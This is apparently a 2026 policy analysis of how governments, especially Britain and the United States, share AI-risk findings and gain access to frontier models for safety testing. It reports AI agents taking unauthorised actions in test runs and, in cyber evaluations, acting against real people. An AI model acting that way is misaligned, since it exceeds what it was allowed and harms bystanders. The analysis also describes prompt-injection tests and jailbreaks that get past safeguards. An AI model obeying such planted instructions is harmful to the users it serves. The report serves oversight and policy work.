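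Under originator control, Britain can't forward what it learns from Washington to other governments without American consent. Suppose American officials tell Britain that a model can disable a certain type of factory controller, and British testers then confirm it. Britain may not send France the American report. It could share its own result if the testers had reached it independently, but that is hard to claim when they learned where to look from the American warning. Britain could ask Washington to add France to the list of recipients, or discuss with France only the tests it had run before the warning arrived.

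### Japan's new clearance law

Japan changed its law partly so that its people could qualify to receive this kind of classified information. Its 2013 secrecy law covered defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, and most people cleared under it were public officials. Japanese companies complained that without clearances they could not join some foreign government projects or meetings on sensitive technology.

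Parliament passed a second law in May 2024, which took effect a year later. It covers information about critical infrastructure and the supply chains of essential goods, including related information from foreign governments, if a leak could harm national security. Officials check an applicant's criminal record, finances, drug and alcohol use, mental health and family ties, but only with the applicant's consent. A clearance lasts up to ten years. Companies can also qualify to hold the information. A person who leaks it faces up to five years in prison.

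A new Japanese law allows engineers who protect banks or electricity grids, where AI-assisted cyber attacks are a concern, to get security clearances. It covers less sensitive secrets, roughly those the United States would mark Confidential, while Japan's 2013 law still governs more sensitive ones. The new law removes one American reason for refusing to share information, but it doesn't require the United States to release any.

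The Japanese government's access to Mythos seems to owe more to diplomacy than to the clearance law. Kyodo News' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic's latest AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during a visit in May 2026 that the government and Japanese financial institutions would have the model within two weeks. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reports that Japan's finance minister confirmed in June that they were among about 150 bodies newly given access. Neither article mentions the clearance law.

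### What the international network has tested

Nine governments and the European Commission founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the institutes as technical organisations that help governments understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI.

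| Exercise | Subject | Models | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Llama 3.1 405B, open | US, Britain and Singapore, with advice from other members |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open | Every member except the US |
| July 2025 | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and cyber attacks | Unnamed open and closed models | Every member except the US |

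The dates are when the network presented each exercise at a meeting or in an announcement. The United States is not on the participant lists for the later two exercises, although the July cyber tests used software that the American centre had published.

The 2024 pilot showed why testers need to see how each other's scores were produced, as well as the scores themselves. The American and Singaporean institutes gave Llama the same eight worked examples before a set of school mathematics problems, but the American institute recorded a score of 96.4 per cent and the Singaporean institute 89.9 per cent. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes exchanged code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to how their software read the answers and to limits on answer length. Singapore's corrected score was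 96.2 per cent. On the reading test, the American score was more than nine points above the British one, partly because the Americans had put more work into the instructions.

If the test had been classified and Singapore had received only the American score, it would have known that the results differed but not why.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language exercise, which used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's rules. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to bypass the rules. A second AI model judged the answers, but people still had to check its judgments, especially when an answer combined a warning with harmful instructions.

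Members of the network did not have equal roles. Singapore ran the tests, built the scoring tools and led the analysis. Kenya marked the Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) found no record that Kenya had direct access to the models or a right to repeat the tests. That study classes the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya had more influence in July, when it wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

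The July exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. In one test, an agent read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. It passed if it did the user's task and ignored the instruction. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the highest pass rate in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. Chatbots in the earlier exercise had reached about 99 per cent in the best cases, although the tasks and models differed. The AI judges disagreed with human markers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases.

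Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the July cyber tests on two open models, using two public sets of hacking challenges. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt produced almost no extra successes. The models encountered faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate their skill.

The two published accounts of these tests disagree about which of the two models performed worse when its output was made more random. UK AISI says only Model F did, while *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says only Model E did. Outsiders can see the contradiction but can't resolve it by repeating the tests, because the models are anonymous.

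No published report on the exercises mentions classified material, and none of the tasks required it. The institutes used public test sets, some material they adapted, and tasks Kenya wrote. The models in the 2024 and February 2025 exercises, and in the July cyber tests, were openly available. But one of the two agents in the July fraud and data-leak tests was a closed model that the report doesn't name, so outsiders can't confirm that it was already on sale.

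In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American centre stayed in the network but promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there (CAISI, 2026).

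The network has not settled how much its members should tell one another about dangerous capabilities. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, members agreed that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but left open what testers should withhold. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a later proposal by Canada's institute to share aims and methods but keep data sets on weapons and cyber attacks secret. The network's first guidance document, completed for a meeting in Seoul that July, carries only the routine marking OFFICIAL and covers ordinary testing practice, such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs.

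### The EU's legal powers and their limits

The EU AI Office is the hardest candidate to assess, because it has stronger legal powers over developers than the British or American institute but a weaker claim to American secrets. The Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier*, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

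The Office's powers apply to companies that put models on the EU market, not to the NSA or an American weapons laboratory. If an American agency has told a developer only that its safeguards need work, the developer has little else to give the Office. If the developer's cleared staff have read a classified report, American law forbids them to share it with the Office without the agency's approval.

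A 2007 agreement gives the EU and the United States a lawful way to share classified information, and it covers the Commission. But the EU has no intelligence service that collects its own secrets, and its treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Office has little to offer in exchange. An American official might also fear that a secret sent to an EU body would spread among 27 governments, even if the terms of release forbade it.

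*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that developers are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. The British institute helps companies fix the weaknesses they show it, but a company that shows the Office a weakness may also be handing over evidence against itself. The analysis also notes that the EU bases its demands on a published law, while the American threshold for reviewing a model is secret. Developers can therefore read the EU's rules and challenge them in court.

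In 2026 the EU still relied on companies' consent for access to their models. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. The Commission had not yet decided which of its bodies would use the model, and its spokesman gave no details of how they would protect it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model went more slowly. Anthropic reportedly told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model (Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*).

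In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed giving it access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Most of these talks took place before the Office could enforce the law, so they don't show how a developer would respond to a formal demand.

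Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. These teams could watch tests and question the engineers, but they would lack the files that show whether an attacker could use the results. French and German agencies are a more promising source. They have their own secret information about weapons and hackers and could advise the Office on what to test, though each government would decide how much to tell Brussels.

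### A small circle or a wide one

Governments that favour a small group worry mainly about leaks. Every new member adds people, computers and offices that a spy could target. An agency that loses a source through someone else's carelessness will share less with everyone afterwards. A small group can also agree more quickly, which matters when a review lasts only 30 days.

But leaving a government out does not protect its citizens. A hospital in Canada may run the same software as one in Ohio, and criminals can attack either with the same model. An AISI spokesperson told ITPro in September that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". According to RUSI's analysis, exclusion may also push countries to build their own models or rely on Chinese ones, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Secrecy can't fully explain such choices,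 since open models are also cheaper and easier to adapt to local languages.

In April 2026, after AISI had tested Mythos, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She added that this should not be seen as weakening the relationship with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She also promised guidance on testing in July, which the network then completed.

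Britain can offer these partners much of its own work, including its testing methods, its practice networks and the results of its independent tests. Several other institutes already use Inspect, Britain's free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Its partners might doubt this, since AISI depends on American companies for models and needs Washington's consent to share some of its secrets. Britain's help would be most useful for open models, which all of these countries can test without permission.

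How many governments should receive the information depends on what they would do with it. There is a strong case for keeping nuclear weapons data within a very small group, and a minister in Tokyo or Ottawa can act on a warning that a model's safeguards are failing without learning what the model said about a bomb. Cyber findings are much less useful if they stay secret, because every organisation that runs the faulty software has to repair it.

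Biological findings are harder to share in part. A health ministry that hears only that a model is dangerous can't tell which vaccines to stockpile or which laboratory orders to watch. To prepare, it would need to know roughly which disease worried the testers, which may be the detail they most want to keep secret.

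## Did the alliance secure British access to American models in 2026?

The alliance helped, but it gave Britain no right to access the models. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off two models for all its customers after the US government barred foreigners from using them. In September Anthropic left the UK institute out of its tests of a third model, and the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed the models. The White House dropped that request in October after British lobbying.

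### The June export directive

On 12 June Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was on general release, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group of customers without some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced model on national security grounds.

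The government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method might have unlocked cyber tasks, such as finding flaws in software, that Anthropic had tried to restrict in Fable 5. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, which administers most American export controls. Greenberg Traurig does not identify the regulation used. Under the department's rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rules normally exempt permanent residents, but the firm mentions no such exemption here. The department can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export without publishing a general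 rule. It did this with Nvidia's advanced chips in 2022 and may have used the same power in this case.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, Americans included, instead of sorting its customers by nationality. Sorting them would have been difficult, because many companies build Claude into software that sends it requests automatically. A request from an American bank's account might come from an employee in Mumbai. Anthropic also had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to one member of the House of Lords.

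The administration let Anthropic restore access only after weeks of negotiations, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

### Were British testers covered?

The reported terms covered British citizens working in London because they are foreign nationals. Giving the work to an American employee would not have solved the institute's problem, since export controls can also restrict sending technology to another country. Nationality made little practical difference while the shutdown lasted. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that both models were unavailable worldwide, according to a transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

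The minister also said the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release. The directive therefore came too late to stop the pre-deployment tests, but it would have interrupted any further work on the models. One peer asked whether Washington had promised to lift the controls if Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. The minister replied that the government was in touch with the Americans, but it was not for her to discuss their export decisions. She did not say whether Britain had asked for the institute to be exempted.

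The institute published results on Mythos 5 later in the summer. Its report of 4 August recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to *Politico*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. It is unclear from the publication date whether the institute ran these tests before 12 June or after Anthropic restored the model.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

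On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to the British institute. Its announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. ITPro reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

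At about the same time, by contrast, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, then its most powerful model, before releasing it to the public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed this out in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, addressed the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee. He noted that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 and that his staff spoke to Anthropic and other companies daily. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* also quotes his defence that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

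That defence is reasonable for capabilities, because leading developers tend to reach similar levels within months of one another. It doesn't apply to safeguards. Each company designs its own, so a test of Astra can't show whether Anthropic's protections against biological misuse still work.

In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) also complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The letter did not mention access to models.

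On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Trump in New York, on a trip he was using to promote the institute as a leader in AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

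Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, in a story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British officials played down the likely effect and stressed that the two governments were working closely together.

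The American official said the White House had made the request to ensure that US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also told Politico that the White House had made it "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The September request was narrower than the June directive. Once a company put a model on general sale, British testers could use it like other customers, but only with the public safeguards on.

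### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give the British government early access to their models without coming into conflict with the US government, according to a Reuters summary in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change in a speech the next day. The change created no new obligation for developers to share their models.

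Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but the request may have come before the first report. Mythos 5.1 launched 40 days before news of the reversal, and the reports of the reversal don't establish whether the institute then received the model.

The Cabinet Office named Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models the institute was testing. Google had announced Argon on 30 September for a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and had voluntarily given the US government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. This is consistent with the US still getting access first, but with Britain waiting less time than before.

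Narayan had lobbied for the change. In a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, he also credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long any agreement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models. Neither government is known to have published the terms of the arrangement.

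Britain still had access to American models in the following weeks. On 1 December the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI said the institute had used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model had gone on general release about two weeks before the results appeared.

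The public can't easily tell whether other developers have been as open. In a written answer in January (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" on the models being tested. The lack of an announcement doesn't mean the institute was refused a model.

### Why a clearance did not help

None of these restrictions was a decision about a person's trustworthiness. The United States did not withdraw recognition of British clearances, and there is no public sign that it stopped sharing intelligence about threats. A British tester with Developed Vetting, a need to know and access to American reports marked for release to Britain could still have no American model to test.

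The institute's cyber team recruits people without full national security vetting. In early September, a new member might have been able to work on GPT-6 Astra while a weapons specialist with the highest clearance waited for access to Mythos 5.1.

| Restriction | Force | Who could lift it | What British testers could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding export control | Commerce Department | Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 |
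| Withholding of Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's decision, in coordination with the US government | Anthropic, probably with the government's agreement | Models from other developers, including GPT-6 Astra |
| September request on new models | A request, with no public claim of legal force | White House, or a developer willing to ignore it | Models already on general sale |

The June directive shows the gap most clearly because it also applied in the United States. It would have barred a cleared British official on secondment to the American testing centre from the two models, but not an uncleared American colleague. It would also have barred a foreign engineer at Anthropic who had helped to build the safeguards that worried the government.

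The agreements behind the alliance gave Britain no way to secure access to American models. UKUSA, the 1961 security agreement and the Mutual Defence Agreement cover governments' own information, and none gives either country a claim on a private company's product. The 2024 memorandum does cover AI models, but national laws and developers' contracts take precedence over it.

The September request could be almost as effective as an order. Anthropic had already lost the use of two models in an afternoon, and any developer that defied the request risked similar treatment. A White House official nevertheless insisted that companies' participation was "voluntary" and that the government did not approve releases, according to The Next Web.

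### Why were the models withheld?

The administration's explanation, that it wanted to secure American systems first, has some independent support. In June an official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. An agency that has just learned of such vulnerabilities would reasonably want time to fix them before more people could use the next model. The policy also did not single out Britain. On 25 June Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the cyber director's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. That request delayed access for most American companies too.

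The explanation accounts less well for why British testers had to wait. Some American organisations received Mythos 5.1 at once, and it is not obvious that all of them would guard it better than a government institute that had handled unreleased models for years. Officials also did not announce in October that they had finished any security work.

The institute's own security record might have given Washington a better argument. The institute had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its agents acted against real people. Ten days before news of the reversal, it announced that it could resume most of its work. The timing is consistent with the incident having influenced the decision, but the American official did not cite it.

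Some British officials saw economic nationalism instead. According to ITPro, they told the Financial Times that the withholding of Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The official's remark about "American companies" supports this reading because it refers to ownership and contains no security reason. There was also political friction, as Burnham wanted a "single set of global principles and standards" for advanced AI, while Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

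But the administration's other decisions are hard to explain by protectionism alone. In the summer it had helped Japan's government and banks obtain an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic also said publicly that it wanted to extend Mythos 5.1 to foreign partners, and Washington gave way to Britain within weeks. The British officials were inferring American motives from outside, and nobody has published evidence that the White House wanted to deny Britain a lasting benefit.

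Anthropic's caution may better explain the case of Mythos 5.1, which the company withheld more than three weeks before Politico reported the government's request. In February the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company had also been through the June shutdown. OpenAI, which had experienced neither, let the British institute test Astra in the same period. If the White House had already imposed the same rule on both companies, Anthropic interpreted it much more strictly.

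LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* instead reports that the White House's request led Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from British officials. This could be right if the request reached Anthropic before September. In that case, OpenAI's decision to share Astra might mean only that American agencies had finished reviewing it. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic did not give the institute an explanation.

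The evidence best supports the view that the United States had a policy of reviewing models first, and that security was a real reason for it. It is less certain that the policy had to delay British access. Anthropic was probably also being cautious in its decision on Mythos 5.1, but its announcement shows that it was consulting the government, so it did not decide entirely alone. The date of the first request would help settle the matter, as would a statement from Anthropic on whether the government had told it to exclude Britain or left it to guess.

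### What Britain had to offer

Washington has not explained the reversal, so any account of its reasons is an inference. The most obvious benefit to the United States is extra testing capacity. The American centre has a far smaller budget than the British institute. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a year in which the government dismissed one director of the centre within days of hiring him and his replacement resigned after a few months. Even if the NSA and the weapons laboratories do the secret work, a second team can find faults they miss.

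Developers benefit directly from British testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. Without this testing, a company would lose free advice at the stage when problems are easiest to fix.

The institute can independently confirm a developer's claims about its models, which makes them more credible. It did so using Zero Energy, a hardened practice network that British specialists spent five months building and that was meant to challenge models for much longer than it did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a report by the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached the company's critical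 level for cyber risk.

The test also helped Britain. The institute wrote in its blog that there was no evidence the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre used the findings to warn organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and advised them to disconnect any system that did not need the internet. Without access to OpenAI's models, British officials would not have had this evidence for their warning.

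Early access doesn't give Britain control over a model's release. In the June debate, a peer alleged that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but did not confirm those findings. She defended the existing system, in which the institute tells developers what it has found and publishes results.

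Britain could try to depend less on American goodwill. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords in June that restrictions on American models "will happen again", and proposed a British model that he thought would cost millions of pounds rather than billions. The government prefers to invest in British AI companies and hardware, for which it has set aside £1.6 billion. A national model could keep some public services running during another shutdown, but it would not help British testers find out how dangerous an American model was.

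A British law could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. This would help compel a reluctant company, and it might also help a company resist an informal White House request to withhold a model. But it could not override a binding American export order. A developer subject to both would have to keep the model off the British market, and the institute would still be unable to test it.
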